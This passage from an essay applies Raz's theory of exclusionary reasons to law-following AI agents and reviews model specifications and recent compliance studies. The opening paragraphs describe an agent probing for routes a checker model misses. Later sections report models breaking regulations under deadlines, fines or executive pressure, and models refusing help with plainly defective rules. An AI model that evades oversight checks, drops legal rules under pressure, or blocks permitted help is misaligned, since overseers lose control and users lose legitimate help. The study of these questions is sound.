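A better filter might be a second language model that reads each proposed action together with the current law. It could allow the deletion that protects the customer and detect the repeal. Judged by their outward behavior, the two models together might pass all four tests. Someone who holds the functional view then has no obvious ground for denying that the pair excludes storage costs, even though one of the models continually acts on them.

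However, the pair passes only as long as the checker catches every route the first model tries. A higher storage bill gives the first model more reason to search for a route the checker will miss, and a more capable model will find more such routes. The bill can then affect what happens to the records. A model that excluded the bill from its own decisions would have no reason to search for these routes.

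### Ranked sources of instruction

Developers have tried to prevent evasion by instructing the model not to attempt it. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new edition includes a note that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

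The Spec ranks instructions by who gives them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI calls this the chain of command, and Mowshowitz finds it fundamentally unchanged. Instructions at the top level, called root, come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override some of the lower principles, and context alone can displace the weakest defaults. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) points out that most of the rules are defaults that can be changed, with firm limits only where people need protection.

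This design does very well on the test about source. If a developer tells the model to keep order records and a user tells it to delete them, the model should follow the developer's instruction even if the user has the better argument. The design also handles one kind of lapse, since a default stops applying when someone entitled to waive it does so.

But a ranking of instructions settles which instruction wins, so by itself it excludes only lower-ranking instructions. Exclusion also concerns facts that aren't instructions, such as the size of the storage bill. An agent could follow the chain of command faithfully and still read "order records" narrowly because the bill is large. Similarly, a general's order overrides a captain's, but a soldier who receives the general's order may still weigh the tradesman's inconvenience.

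Other parts of the Spec come closer to Raz's distinction between thinking about a reason and acting on it. OpenAI wants the model to consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked, and to raise those consequences where appropriate. But in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment". So GPT may tell a user that she will probably regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as her decision not to send it. OpenAI extends the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself.

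A root-level rule about side effects is closer still to Raz's exclusionary reasons. GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even when a task shows signs of being a simulation or a test. In Raz's terms, OpenAI is excluding those signs from consideration. The model may notice convincing signs, but it should not treat them as a reason to ignore side effects. The rule is limited in scope and includes the condition under which it lapses.

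OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the revision partly by models' need for good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. This need is compatible with exclusion, which still leaves the model much to judge. The two conflict only if the model uses its judgment to decide whether an instruction that clearly applies is worth following.

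### Specifications the model reasons from

A developer can also train a model to reason from a written account of how it should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* mostly gives its model Claude factors and priorities to weigh to reach an overall judgment, so its usual method is the one Moore and Himma would recommend. When it announced the document, Anthropic argued that a model needs broad principles to cope with new situations, and that people can apply rules badly in circumstances nobody foresaw.

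Anthropic makes an exception for "hard constraints", which rule out a few especially dangerous kinds of conduct, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Its reason is that bright lines can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable. Heuer gave predictability as one benefit of exclusion in human promises.

In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic asked Claude not to weigh the hard constraints against other considerations, because they set the limits of acceptable action. If someone offers a seemingly compelling argument for crossing one, Claude should stay firm, though it may acknowledge that the argument is interesting. Anthropic meant the constraints mainly for flagrant cases and left less clear cases to Claude's ordinary judgment.

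If the training works, a hard constraint excludes reasons. Anthropic wants Claude to reach the refusal itself. A filter, which the talk of boundaries suggests, would exclude only options, and it would act on an agent that had already decided to do the forbidden thing. The advice about arguments also concerns reasons directly, since Claude may consider an argument and even fail to find a flaw in it, but this should not change what Claude does. Jeremy takes much the same attitude to his friend's advice about the van. A hard constraint excludes far more reasons than most directives Raz discussed, because it is supposed to exclude every benefit of crossing it.

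Anthropic also explains the reasoning behind the constraints, because it wants Claude to understand them and "ideally agree". This fits poorly with the test about source, because a model that refuses only because it finds the explanation convincing is responding to the merits, and a cleverer argument might change its mind. The model is treating the constraint as settled if it would refuse even when the explanation failed to convince it. The word "ideally" suggests that Anthropic wants Claude to refuse even if it disagrees. Explanations may still be useful, since a model that understands a rule's purpose will probably be better at recognising the cases the rule covers.

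Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide development from 2027. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026), it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

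The ranking is a strict priority among values, with the advantages and drawbacks of any such ordering. The requirement to fail is more interesting because it excludes a reason. An agent usually breaks a rule because doing so would help to finish the job. Microsoft wants the value of finishing the job to count as a reason for trying every permitted method, but not as a reason for evasion. The scope of this exclusion is sensible, though Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train a model.

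A specification describes the disposition a developer hopes to produce. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution, and Constantin reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that Anthropic gives little information about how it uses the constitution in Claude's training. Without that information, outsiders can't tell from the text whether a hard constraint has become an exclusionary reason for the model or only a very weighty one.

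### From company rules to statutes

Companies wrote these documents as rules for their own products. The law enters OpenAI's Spec as part of a company instruction. Mowshowitz notes, with some disapproval, that the new edition puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" as something root-level rules should prevent. A model that obeys this instruction follows the law because OpenAI told it to, and the law's place in the ranking depends on OpenAI continuing to support it.

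Even so, much of the design could carry over. A developer doesn't need to train a model on every statute separately, because one general default, in Horty's sense, could cover them all: if a valid law forbids an action, don't do it. The model would fill in the details when it reads the law. Exclusion is harder to generalise because statutes rarely list the reasons they exclude, so the model would have to work out the scope of each exclusion from the statute's wording and purpose.

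Hard constraints are a poorer analogy for law. They are few and all prohibitions, so Claude can satisfy them all by refusing to act. Statutes are numerous, and many require action. If the retailer has a duty to warn customers about a data breach, an agent that does nothing breaks the law. Legislatures also often don't explain their laws, so a model that obeyed only rules it had come to agree with would be unreliable in the cases where an authority is useful.

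A human can decide the doubtful cases. Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work, setting out rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision to a human. The retailer could require the agent to stop and ask whenever a serious reason seems to fall outside a statute's scope. This would work for most records, though perhaps not for the customer whose stalker is already in the database.

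The agent must also find out which law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several possible answers, including the law where the system operates, where its servers are, or where the affected people live. They suggest giving AI systems regularly updated databases of the law in each jurisdiction, which would help an agent notice when a statute has lapsed. But the storage bill could also influence the agent's choice of jurisdiction. If one country requires six years of storage and another requires two, the agent might become more inclined to apply the second country's law as the bill rises.

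## How a weighing agent and an excluding agent differ in hard cases

An agent that gives the retention statute heavy weight and an agent that excludes storage costs from its decision both keep the order records when storage is cheap and nobody is in danger. The two agents can differ only when the reasons for deleting the records become strong, and whether they do differ depends on what kind of reasons those are.

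Suppose a weighing agent, which acts on the total balance of reasons, gives the statute a weight of 100. An excluding agent gives the same statute an ordinary force of only 30, but doesn't let cost or convenience influence whether it deletes the records. The scope of the exclusion is limited to those two kinds of reason, so all others still count.

In a passage that Himma quotes, Raz proposed that a rule, as a reason for the required action, "merely relays the force" of the reasons behind it. If the legislature wanted customers to have proof of purchase and tax inspectors to be able to check the accounts, and these aims together are worth 30, the statute is worth 30 too, which may seem low for a law. The excluding agent complies firmly mostly because it ignores some of the reasons against complying.

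### Why no single weight gives the same answers

Suppose the storage company raises its prices, so that deleting the old records would save an amount worth 150. The weighing agent deletes them, because 150 is more than 100. The excluding agent keeps them, because the saving doesn't count and nothing else favours deletion.

Now suppose storage is cheap, but a violent ex-husband has broken into the database and is looking for a customer's new address. Deleting her record would protect her, which is a reason with a weight of 45. The statute makes no exception for such cases, but it does not exclude danger to a person as a reason. The excluding agent deletes the record because its reasons for keeping it weigh only 30, while the weighing agent keeps it because its reasons for doing so weigh 100.

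No single weight would make the weighing agent act correctly in both cases. It would need a weight above 150 to keep the records despite the saving, but below 45 to delete the endangered customer's record. If a developer raised the weight to 200 to stop the agent from deleting records to save money, the agent would also keep a customer's record whenever the danger to the customer was worth less than 200.

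This is a problem for Himma's suggestion that Jeremy could treat his order as a weighty reason that only exceptional cases outweigh. A heavy weight can reproduce either of the excluding agent's answers, but it can reproduce both only if it varies with the opposing reasons. Himma's view that moral reasons always outweigh self-interest offers a natural way to do this. If obeying the statute is a moral requirement and the saving is only profit, the saving can never outweigh the statute, but the danger to the customer still can. But if the database belongs to a charity that would spend the saving on meals for homeless people, the saving is a moral reason too, and Himma's agent has to weigh it. The excluding agent still ignores it because it is a cost of compliance.

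The case of the endangered customer's record also exposes double counting. An agent could ignore costs perfectly but still add the statute, at 30, to the legislature's reasons for it, also worth 30. It would then count 60 for keeping the record against 45 for the danger to the customer, so it would keep the record and leave the customer exposed. An agent that lets the statute replace those reasons counts only 30 for keeping the record, so it deletes the record. The storage saving would never expose the error, because both agents ignore that saving.

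A tester could look for double counting by adding a paragraph to the agent's instructions that explains why the legislature passed the statute. If the agent already treats the statute as replacing those reasons, the explanation shouldn't make it firmer about complying. The result would need careful interpretation, though, because an explanation can also tell the agent something new about what the statute covers.

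### Raising the storage bill

The simplest way to tell the two agents apart is to raise the storage bill step by step and record how often each one breaks the rule. Language models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the tester needs a rate and not a single reply. A common model of such choices is the logistic rule, on which the probability of a violation is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*x* − *w*)/*s*))

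where *x* is the strength of the inducement, *w* is the weight of the rule, *s* is the amount of noise and *e* is about 2.718. When the inducement equals the weight, the agent breaks the rule half of the time. The noise determines how far the inducement must move from that point before the choice becomes nearly certain. With a noise of 20, the rates are as follows.

| Saving from deletion | Weighing agent, weight 100 | Weighing agent, weight 300 | Excluding agent, force 30 |
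|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 18% |
| 50 | 8% | under 0.01% | 18% |
| 100 | 50% | under 0.01% | 18% |
| 150 | 92% | 0.06% | 18% |
| 200 | 99% | 0.7% | 18% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 50% | 18% |

If we graphed how often each agent breaks the rule as the saving grows, the first weighing agent's rate would climb in an S-shaped curve and the excluding agent's would be a horizontal line. That line sits above zero because a force of 30 gives only modest protection against this much noise. With a noise of 5, the excluding agent's rate would be about 0.2 percent. At the current noise level, it breaks the rule more often than the first weighing agent until the saving reaches 70. The evidence of exclusion is therefore the line's flat slope, while its height reflects how reliably the agent follows the rule. A retailer whose savings were always small might reasonably prefer the weighing agent.

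### What else produces a flat line

A violation rate that stays flat over a limited range of savings is weak evidence that an agent excludes those savings from its reasoning. An agent that gives the statute a weight of 300 appears to obey it perfectly when breaking it saves up to 100. At a saving of 150, it breaks the rule about once in 1,800 trials, so a tester who ran 1,000 would more likely than not see no violations. The tester also can't keep raising the saving indefinitely, because the agent may stop believing the figures. The violation rate will then stay flat because the inducement has stopped growing.

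Weights that vary with the kind of reason can also imitate exclusion. Suppose an agent gives the statute a weight of 30, counts danger in full and counts savings at a tenth of their value. A saving of 150 then counts as 15, so the agent keeps the records, while a danger of 45 still leads it to delete the customer's record. The excluding agent would do the same in both cases, but this agent would let a saving above 300 outweigh the statute. As the argument about reweighting showed, it would exclude savings only if it counted them at exactly zero. Another agent might count every saving, however large, as at most 25. No saving could then outweigh the statute by itself, but the agent would still count it as a reason.

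Piller (2006) argues that attitude-related reasons explain Raz's examples equally well. These are, roughly, reasons to have an attitude because of the benefits of having it, not because of the merits of its object. Piller adds that people weigh these reasons against others, so they give no ground for treating exclusion as a separate way of defeating a reason. If both explanations predict the same choices, conduct alone won't settle the dispute.

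A more sensitive test starts with an undecided agent. The tester raises the danger to the customer until the agent deletes her record half the time, and then changes the storage bill. The agent with a weight of 300 needs a danger of 300 to reach that point, but a saving of 20 then raises its deletion rate from 50 to 73 percent. A saving of 150 raises the rate to 68 percent for the agent that counts savings at a tenth and to 78 percent for the agent that caps them at 25. The excluding agent stays at 50 percent whatever the bill. A few hundred trials could detect differences of this size, although a small enough discount factor would still go undetected.

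This test uses mixed motives, which Moore says he never saw Raz address. Suppose the danger is worth 20 and the saving 15. Neither alone outweighs a force of 30, but together they do. Moore says the US Supreme Court has dealt with a similar question about taxes, which Congress must pass to raise revenue and not to regulate. The Court accepts mixed motives as long as revenue was the "primary motive". By that standard, an agent that deleted the record mainly because of the danger would pass, even if it would have kept the record without the saving. But it would not be an excluding agent, because the saving changed its decision.

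### Laws made without power or by mistake

Suppose a statute allows a records agency to set retention periods of up to six years, and the agency orders retailers to keep records for ten. Raz would call this a mistake about jurisdiction. An excluding agent can discover it by comparing the order with the statute, without judging how long records are useful. For records more than six years old, the order no longer excludes other reasons, so the agent can again count storage costs as a reason not to keep them. A weighing agent reaches the same result if it gives weight only to valid rules.

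The two agents differ when they doubt that the order is valid. If the chance that it is valid is even, a weighing agent may sensibly halve the order's weight to 50 and delete the records for a saving of 60. An excluding agent should decide whether the order is valid, without considering the saving, and act on its answer. If it instead averages the two possibilities, a saving of 150 counts for 75, against at most 30 for keeping the records, so doubt about validity is enough to defeat the exclusion.

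Raz's answer works only if an authority's limits are reasonably clear. *The Limits of Razian Authority* rejects Himma's charge that the service conception has no substantive limits, but says Raz sets them out "reluctantly and equivocally". It takes more seriously Scott Hershovitz's procedural objection that, by the normal justification thesis alone, a rational and expert dictator seems to qualify as a legitimate authority. The records agency case raises the same problem on a small scale. If ten years would serve retailers and customers better, the agent has no reason, on the thesis alone, to care that the agency had no power to order it.

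The agent must also be able to find out whether the authority is legitimate. Placani (2021) treats this "knowability" requirement as crucial to Raz's account and doubts that subjects can meet it. Courts can help with part of the problem. Psarras (2025), in *Pre-emptive reasons, dispositions, and the authority of law*, argues that a court can assess the authority of some directives without judging their content. But a court may take years to rule. Until then the agent needs a presumption, and the most obvious one is that an official order is valid unless it is plainly invalid.

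A law can also be wrong even when it is within the lawmaker's powers. If a statute requires a firm to keep its records until 31 February, either agent can notice the clear mistake without weighing anything. Raz left open whether clear mistakes stop a directive from binding, so his theory doesn't settle whether the excluding agent should treat the statute as void or look for a sensible reading.

A great mistake is more troublesome when it isn't clear. Suppose two years would have been long enough, and the real benefits of keeping older records are worth only 5. Both agents still keep them despite the storage bill. An agent that treated the statute only as evidence would recalculate, and a danger to a customer with a weight of 10 would be enough to make it delete her record. The excluding agent would leave her exposed, because it doesn't check whether the 30 is right.

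Rocchè, in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, classes Raz's account among theories that recommend a less than ideal way of deciding because it does best in the long run. Such a policy requires obeying some great mistakes in order to avoid more of them. One objection is that an agent may know that it is facing one of the bad cases. Raz could reply that it would have to redo the legislature's work to know this. That reply is good for a busy shopkeeper but weaker for an AI agent that can redo the work in seconds. A better argument for the AI agent to obey the law is that its fast calculation may be less reliable than the legislature's slow one.

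Heuer adds that someone who misunderstands a mistaken directive may, by luck, do better than someone who follows it. For example, an agent that misread "six years" as "two years" would do what the legislature should have required. Heuer accepts this but denies that such luck discredits the exclusionary reason. Anyone who tested agents only by the results of their decisions would score the agent that misread the directive above the one that followed it.

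### Gaps and conflicts between laws

Suppose the statute protects "order records", customers sometimes order by telephone, and no court has decided whether a recording of the call counts. Like the Segway rider in the park, the agent must use its own judgment about the rule's purpose, which is close to a judge's job. Moreso's separate doubts about judges and citizens suggest that an agent might need different habits for interpreting a law and for simply obeying one.

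Interpretation matters far more to the excluding agent. With a saving of 150, the weighing agent deletes the recordings on either reading. For the excluding agent, the saving counts in full on one reading and not at all on the other, so a small change in how it reads the word "record" reverses the decision. An excluded reason can therefore most easily influence the decision through interpretation. A tester could ask the agent whether recordings are order records, mentioning a low storage bill in half of the trials and a high one in the rest. If the answers vary with the bill, the agent isn't excluding it.

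Valid laws can also conflict. Suppose a privacy statute requires the retailer to delete a customer's records on request, and the retention statute forbids it. A weighing agent that gives every law a weight of 100 faces a tie, so even the smallest saving in storage costs makes it delete the records. An excluding agent also deletes them if it gives the privacy statute an ordinary force of 40, because that is more than the retention statute's 30. The agent doesn't count the storage savings, because the retention statute still excludes cost as a reason for breaking it.

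Raz can accept this comparison, since on his view the stronger reason wins when reasons of the same order conflict. Himma thinks people simply weigh conflicting moral requirements, and that looking for exclusionary reasons would further complicate an already messy decision. Himma is right about the main comparison but overlooks the tie-breaker, where exclusion stops the agent from relying on a reason that neither legislature wanted to matter.

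The harder problem is how to set the weights of 30 and 40. An agent that has to estimate how much each law is worth is judging the laws' merits again. Legal systems reduce this problem with rules for resolving conflicts, such as that a later statute prevails over an earlier one, or a specific statute over a general one. These rules fit Raz's account well because an agent can apply them without weighing privacy against record-keeping. But the rules can themselves conflict, as when the earlier statute is the more specific one, and then the agent should probably ask a lawyer.

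### A user who keeps arguing

Suppose a manager repeatedly asks the agent to delete the records. When the saving is worth 50, the weighing agent agrees about 8 percent of the time. If each decision is independent, the chance that it agrees at least once in twenty requests is about 79 percent. Better arguments would raise both probabilities by making the saving look larger.

Arguments about money don't affect the excluding agent, but repetition does. With a noise of 20, it gives in to each request 18 percent of the time, so the manager has a 98 percent chance of succeeding within twenty requests. To resist, the agent needs to treat its first refusal as settling the matter until someone raises a new kind of reason. Raz thought that decisions, like orders, give exclusionary reasons. Moore denies that people can bind themselves just by deciding, but he allows that an earlier decision made in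 better conditions can be good evidence of what to do. Moore's view is enough for this case, because the agent made its first decision before it had read nineteen more messages from an annoyed manager.

Raz's motivational sense of exclusion allows the agent to keep discussing storage costs, though Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, notes that some critics also attribute to Raz a "consideration" model, which would rule this out. Moore reports that the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach thought it immoral even to think about consequences that might justify breaching a grave moral prohibition. His best construal of their view is that thinking about a breach is dangerous because it may lead to one, and he considers a ban on such thinking suitable only for children and other beginners in ethics.

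Some AI agents may resemble the beginners. If writing three paragraphs about storage costs makes a model more likely to delete the records, its developer has a practical reason to keep the discussion short. But an agent that stopped reading would miss the fifteenth message, in which the manager mentions the customer's ex-husband.

A dishonest manager can exploit this by inventing an ex-husband. A false danger worth 45 is enough to persuade the excluding agent, while the weighing agent would need one worth more than 100. Excluding costs therefore protects an agent from any exaggeration about money but makes it easier to deceive about safety. The remedy is to demand better evidence for reasons outside the scope of the exclusion, or to pass such claims to a human. The weighing agent would have to check every kind of claim, including the size of the storage bill.

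In *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons*, Gur (2018) criticises weighing in humans on similar grounds. People favour their own interests, give too much importance to whatever comes easily to mind, and discount the future too heavily. They also tend not to notice these biases. Gur argues that law is useful partly because its structure counteracts them, and that it can't do this well if everyone reweighs each law when tempted to break it. A model that gives too much weight to the latest vivid message would have a comparable problem.

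### When obedience would be disastrous

Suppose the storage bill grows until paying it would bankrupt the retailer and put 2,000 people out of work. The weighing agent would delete the records, while the excluding agent, as described so far, would keep them until the company collapsed. Most people would think it absurd to let the company fail in order to keep old receipts.

Raz's theory allows a statute to exclude ordinary costs but not ruinous ones. An agent that followed such a statute would behave the same way as the cost rose, then change suddenly. But a weighing agent that gave the statute a weight of 300 and had very little noise in its choices would show the same pattern. To tell them apart, a tester would have to return to the undecided agent and see whether a modest cost sways it.

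A limit that depends on the stakes also gives odd results when harms accumulate. Suppose the statute excludes dangers worth less than 50, and leaking the old records would expose ten customers to a danger worth 10 each. An agent that considers the records one at a time keeps them all, because each danger is too small to count, but one that considers them together finds a danger of 100 and deletes them. Robert Nozick spoke of "moral catastrophes" that suddenly make previously excluded consequences count. Moore rejects this picture in favour of the water behind the dam.

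In arguing against preemption, Gur first observes that competent lawmakers sometimes err and that even good general rules occasionally require something terrible. Some of these cases are so grave and obvious that a decent person must disobey. Nobody can list them all in advance, so a defender of Raz must rely on broad limits, such as that a directive doesn't exclude grave harms from consideration. Gur argues that applying such limits depends on the weight of the reasons for and against complying, and that an exclusionary reason cannot coherently depend on that weight. Psarras, who defends preemption against another of Gur's objections, concedes that justified disobedience is a serious challenge.

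Part of the challenge disappears if the law provides an exception. Ehrenberg (2013) distinguishes exceptions that the law allows for pressing concerns from cases where pressing concerns defeat a directive that makes no exception. The agent that deletes the endangered customer's record has stayed within the law if the retailer can plead necessity. Otherwise it has broken the law, though perhaps it was right to do so. A developer could build a law-following AI that recognised legal exceptions but refused to act when the law made none. The AI would then have to hand those decisions to a human quickly.

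The excluding agent's conduct in hard cases depends on how it decides which reasons the law excludes. As Moore describes common thought, a command or promise seems to exclude every reason except the one it creates. If the retention statute did that, the excluding agent would leave the endangered customer's record in place and would act just like an agent that gave the statute infinite weight. The agents differ in her case only because the exclusion has a limited scope.

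Heuer, explaining Raz's theory of authority, answers more precisely that a directive excludes the reasons that the authority considered *or should have considered*. These two tests can give different results in the case of the endangered customer. If the legislators never thought about violent ex-husbands, the first test lets the agent act on the danger to her. But a careful legislature would have thought about them, so under the second test the agent must ignore the danger because the legislators should have considered it, even though they carelessly overlooked it. Excluding only the reasons they actually considered avoids this result, but the agent would then need evidence of what hundreds of legislators had in mind.

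Working from the statute's purpose is more promising. Moore notes that Heuer ties the scope of an exclusionary reason to the nature of the reasons it protects. Customers and tax inspectors can't rely on records that firms delete whenever storage gets expensive, so the statute has to exclude cost and convenience as reasons for deletion. The records would still be reliable enough if firms occasionally deleted one to save a life. Psarras would let courts determine the scope through interpretation, and a developer could copy any such rulings into the agent's instructions.

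Gur's objection still has some force. An agent that treats danger as outside the exclusion's scope must still judge whether a particular danger is grave enough, which is weighing. But it never has to judge whether the storage bill, the reason that comes up every month, is high enough. If the exclusion covers ordinary costs but not ruin, the agent must recognise ruin, preferably from a sign such as imminent insolvency that doesn't change with every increase in the bill.

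The table uses the same numbers as before, with a weight of 100 for the weighing agent and a force of 30 for the excluding agent.

| Hard case | Weighing agent | Excluding agent | Raz's answer | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmaker exceeded its powers | Lowers the weight as doubt about validity grows | Stops excluding costs if it finds the order invalid | The order does not bind outside the lawmaker's jurisdiction | The limits may be unclear, and courts are slow |
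| Clear mistake | Can notice it without weighing | Can notice it without weighing | Leaves open whether the directive binds | The agent still needs a rule for what to do next |
| Great but unclear mistake | Keeps the records unless the saving exceeds 100 | Keeps the records whatever the saving | Obedience does better over many cases | An agent may know that this case is an exception |
| Gap in the law | Deletes for a saving of 150 on either reading | Its decision depends on the reading | The agent must judge until an official decides | The saving may influence the reading |
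| Two valid laws conflict | A small saving can break a tie | Compares the laws and ignores the saving | The stronger first-order reason prevails | Comparing the laws may mean judging their merits |
| User keeps arguing | Gives way to a large enough reason of any kind | Resists arguments about cost but not a false danger worth 45 | The agent may listen but not act on excluded reasons | Discussion may change the agent's conduct |
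| Danger to a customer worth 45 | Keeps her record | Deletes her record | Her safety is outside the scope | Someone has to decide that it is |
| Ruinous storage bill | Deletes the records | Keeps them, unless the scope stops short of ruin | A directive need not exclude grave harms | Finding the limit may require weighing |

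## What tests of language models show so far

Researchers have begun to test what language models do when a rule conflicts with a user's request or with the model's own task. Most of these experiments measure how often a model complies with the rule. To distinguish a model that weighs the rule against reasons for breaking it from one that treats the rule as excluding those reasons, researchers also have to vary the reasons and check whether the compliance rate changes.

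### Refusing to help people break bad rules

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models distinguish rules that deserve compliance from rules that don't. They had a language model write 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. In four of the five families of requests, something undermines the rule's claim to compliance. The fifth is a control, in which nothing is wrong with the rule or the body that made it.

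| Family | Example of the type | Models helped |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Exceeding a fire code's limit on occupancy | 4.2% |
| Illegitimate authority | A flight attendant with no power to do so orders a passenger to delete photos | 32.9% |
| Defective content | A workplace bans red clothing for no reason | about 24% |
| Unfair application | A new tax rule covers income earned before it existed | about 24% |
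| Justified exception | A hiker must cross private farmland before dark because a flood has destroyed the path | 22.7% |

The rules came from 19 types of authority, including national governments, parents, landlords and sports clubs. The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, where a configuration is a model with reasoning turned on or off. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged each response without knowing which model had written it. A response counted as help only if it enabled the user to do what they had asked about. Responses that offered only sympathy or advice to see a lawyer counted as refusals. Two human reviewers agreed closely with the judge on whether responses helped.

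Overall, the models refused 75.4 percent of requests to evade defective rules. The average refusal rate was above 60 percent for most combinations of defect and authority, and it varied most when the authority was illegitimate. Differences between models were much larger than differences between these combinations. Grok-4 helped evade defective rules in 58 percent of cases, but it also helped evade sound rules in 33.5 percent, so it was mainly more permissive. Claude Opus 4.6 helped in 33.1 percent of cases with defective rules and 2.9 percent with sound ones. All five GPT-5.4 configurations helped in less than 11 percent of cases with defective rules.

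More than half of the requests called for dangerous knowledge, such as how to defeat an alarm, which explains some of these refusals. When Pattison and colleagues set those requests aside, the models still refused 59.6 percent of the time. But Gemini 3.1 Pro did quite well on the remaining cases, helping with 64.3 percent of the requests involving defective rules and 4.3 percent of those involving sound ones.

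The models often noticed what was wrong with a rule and still refused to help. In one case, a pregnant woman belongs to a faith group whose men eat first and whose women get only broth, and she asks how to set food aside unnoticed. GPT-5.4 recognised that the rule was unfair and suggested medical and advocacy steps, but it wouldn't explain how to hide the food. The judge found that models examined the defect in 57.5 percent of all responses to defective rules, including those that helped, compared with 4.5 percent in the control cases. Among refusals the figure was 56.5 percent, so models examined the defect and still declined in about 43 percent of all responses to defective rules. The true share is probably lower, because the judge credited models with examining the defect more readily than the human reviewers did.

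Recognising a reason without acting on it looks a lot like exclusion. Jeremy, too, can grant that his friend has a point and still take the van. But the rules in this study bound the users, not the models, and the faith group gave GPT-5.4 no instructions. If the model was following a directive, it was probably its developer's policy on helping people break rules. The study therefore provides little evidence of how the model would treat a rule addressed to it.

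A weighing agent could also have produced these results. The researchers didn't vary the strength of the user's reasons, and the judge found that about 70 percent of the refusals cited a separate harm, such as a risk to the user's health. Pattison and colleagues suspect this figure is too high. Even so, a model that gave such harms a lot of weight would often acknowledge the defect and still refuse.

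If the refusals do come from exclusion, it is not the kind Raz described. An agent following Raz's account might well refuse many of the requests about defective content, since a legitimate authority's mistakes usually still bind. But it should help most when the authority is illegitimate, because the exclusion lapses, and when an exception is justified, because the exclusion doesn't cover it. The models did help most when the authority was illegitimate, but they still refused two thirds of those requests, and they helped least when an exception was justified.

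The study's definition of illegitimacy is also broader than Raz's. It includes a sensible curfew imposed by a military junta, which a shopkeeper might have good reason to treat as binding on the normal justification thesis alone. The flight attendant case is a better test because the order is outside the attendant's jurisdiction. Pattison and colleagues report a single rate for both kinds of case. Whether a model should judge an authority's legitimacy at all is a separate question.

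### Agents whose own task conflicts with a law

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve models a task that conflicted with a regulation. Each model played a purchasing assistant in a company's workplace chat, and a colleague asked it which of five suppliers should provide printer toner. The cheapest charged $2,800. The cheapest supplier with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver. The model's standing instructions mentioned a state regulation on purchases over $1,000. The researchers varied the wording of the regulation, what they said about fines, and the pressure from the colleague, with 25 runs for each condition.

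Ten of the twelve models complied every time when the instructions said the regulation required certified suppliers but didn't mention a fine. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100 percent to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 48 percent for Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100.

An agent that gave the regulation a fixed weight would have broken it less often when the instructions mentioned a fine. Breaking the rule saved $2,400 in both conditions, and the researchers put the expected fine at about $480, which made the violation slightly less attractive. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. In Raz's terms, the model may have treated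 the regulation as settling the matter until the fine was mentioned, and then as one reason to weigh against others. But a model that had been weighing the regulation all along would also have broken it more often if it had assumed a much larger penalty until the instructions mentioned a small one.

Wording also affected compliance. In a milder version of the regulation with a larger penalty, Gemini complied 64 percent of the time when the instructions called the penalty a "fine" and 28 percent when they called it a "charge". The expected cost was the same in both cases, so the model seems to have responded to whether the state was forbidding the purchase or putting a price on it.

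The five models that stayed at 100 percent might be treating the rule as an exclusionary reason, but this part of the experiment can't show it because the saving was always $2,400. A model that would break the rule for $10,000 but not for $2,400 would also have stayed at 100 percent.

A deadline had a much larger effect than the fine. When the instructions described the regulation without calling it a requirement and said that an audit was unlikely, GPT-OSS-120B, one of the steadiest models, still complied in at least 84 percent of runs. When the colleague added that the toner was needed fast and the certified suppliers were too slow, every model's compliance fell to 9 percent or below. Convenience is the sort of reason that a purchasing rule ought to exclude, and here it clearly influenced the decision. The evidence would be stronger if the wording had been firmer, because a reader could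 have taken it to mean that uncertified purchases were allowed but might cost extra. An instruction to follow all applicable laws, whatever the user asked, restored Qwen 3.5 Flash's compliance to 100 percent, but no other model got above 45 percent.

Okamoto and colleagues also found that, when no fine was mentioned, compliance averaged 69 percent if the instructions mentioned only the regulation and 94 percent if they mentioned complaints from local community groups. A model that treated the regulation as settling the matter would have complied without the complaints.

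Refusing once may help a model hold firm against users who keep arguing. With a small fine in force, DeepSeek V3.2 kept only 25 percent of its compliant recommendations after a manager's order in the next message. If it had already resisted a manager's order in the first message, it kept 95 percent. However, the runs that resisted once may have been more inclined to resist anyway.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, tested a wider range of rules. They took 847 rules from sources such as the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and security standards, and built simulated databases and file systems in which agents could follow or break them. Without pressure, the six models in one comparison scored between 94 and 99 percent for compliance. An order from a senior executive cut scores by 49 points on average, vague instructions by 38, a deadline by 35 and an emotional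 appeal by 29. GPT-5's score fell from 99 to 40 percent under the executive's order.

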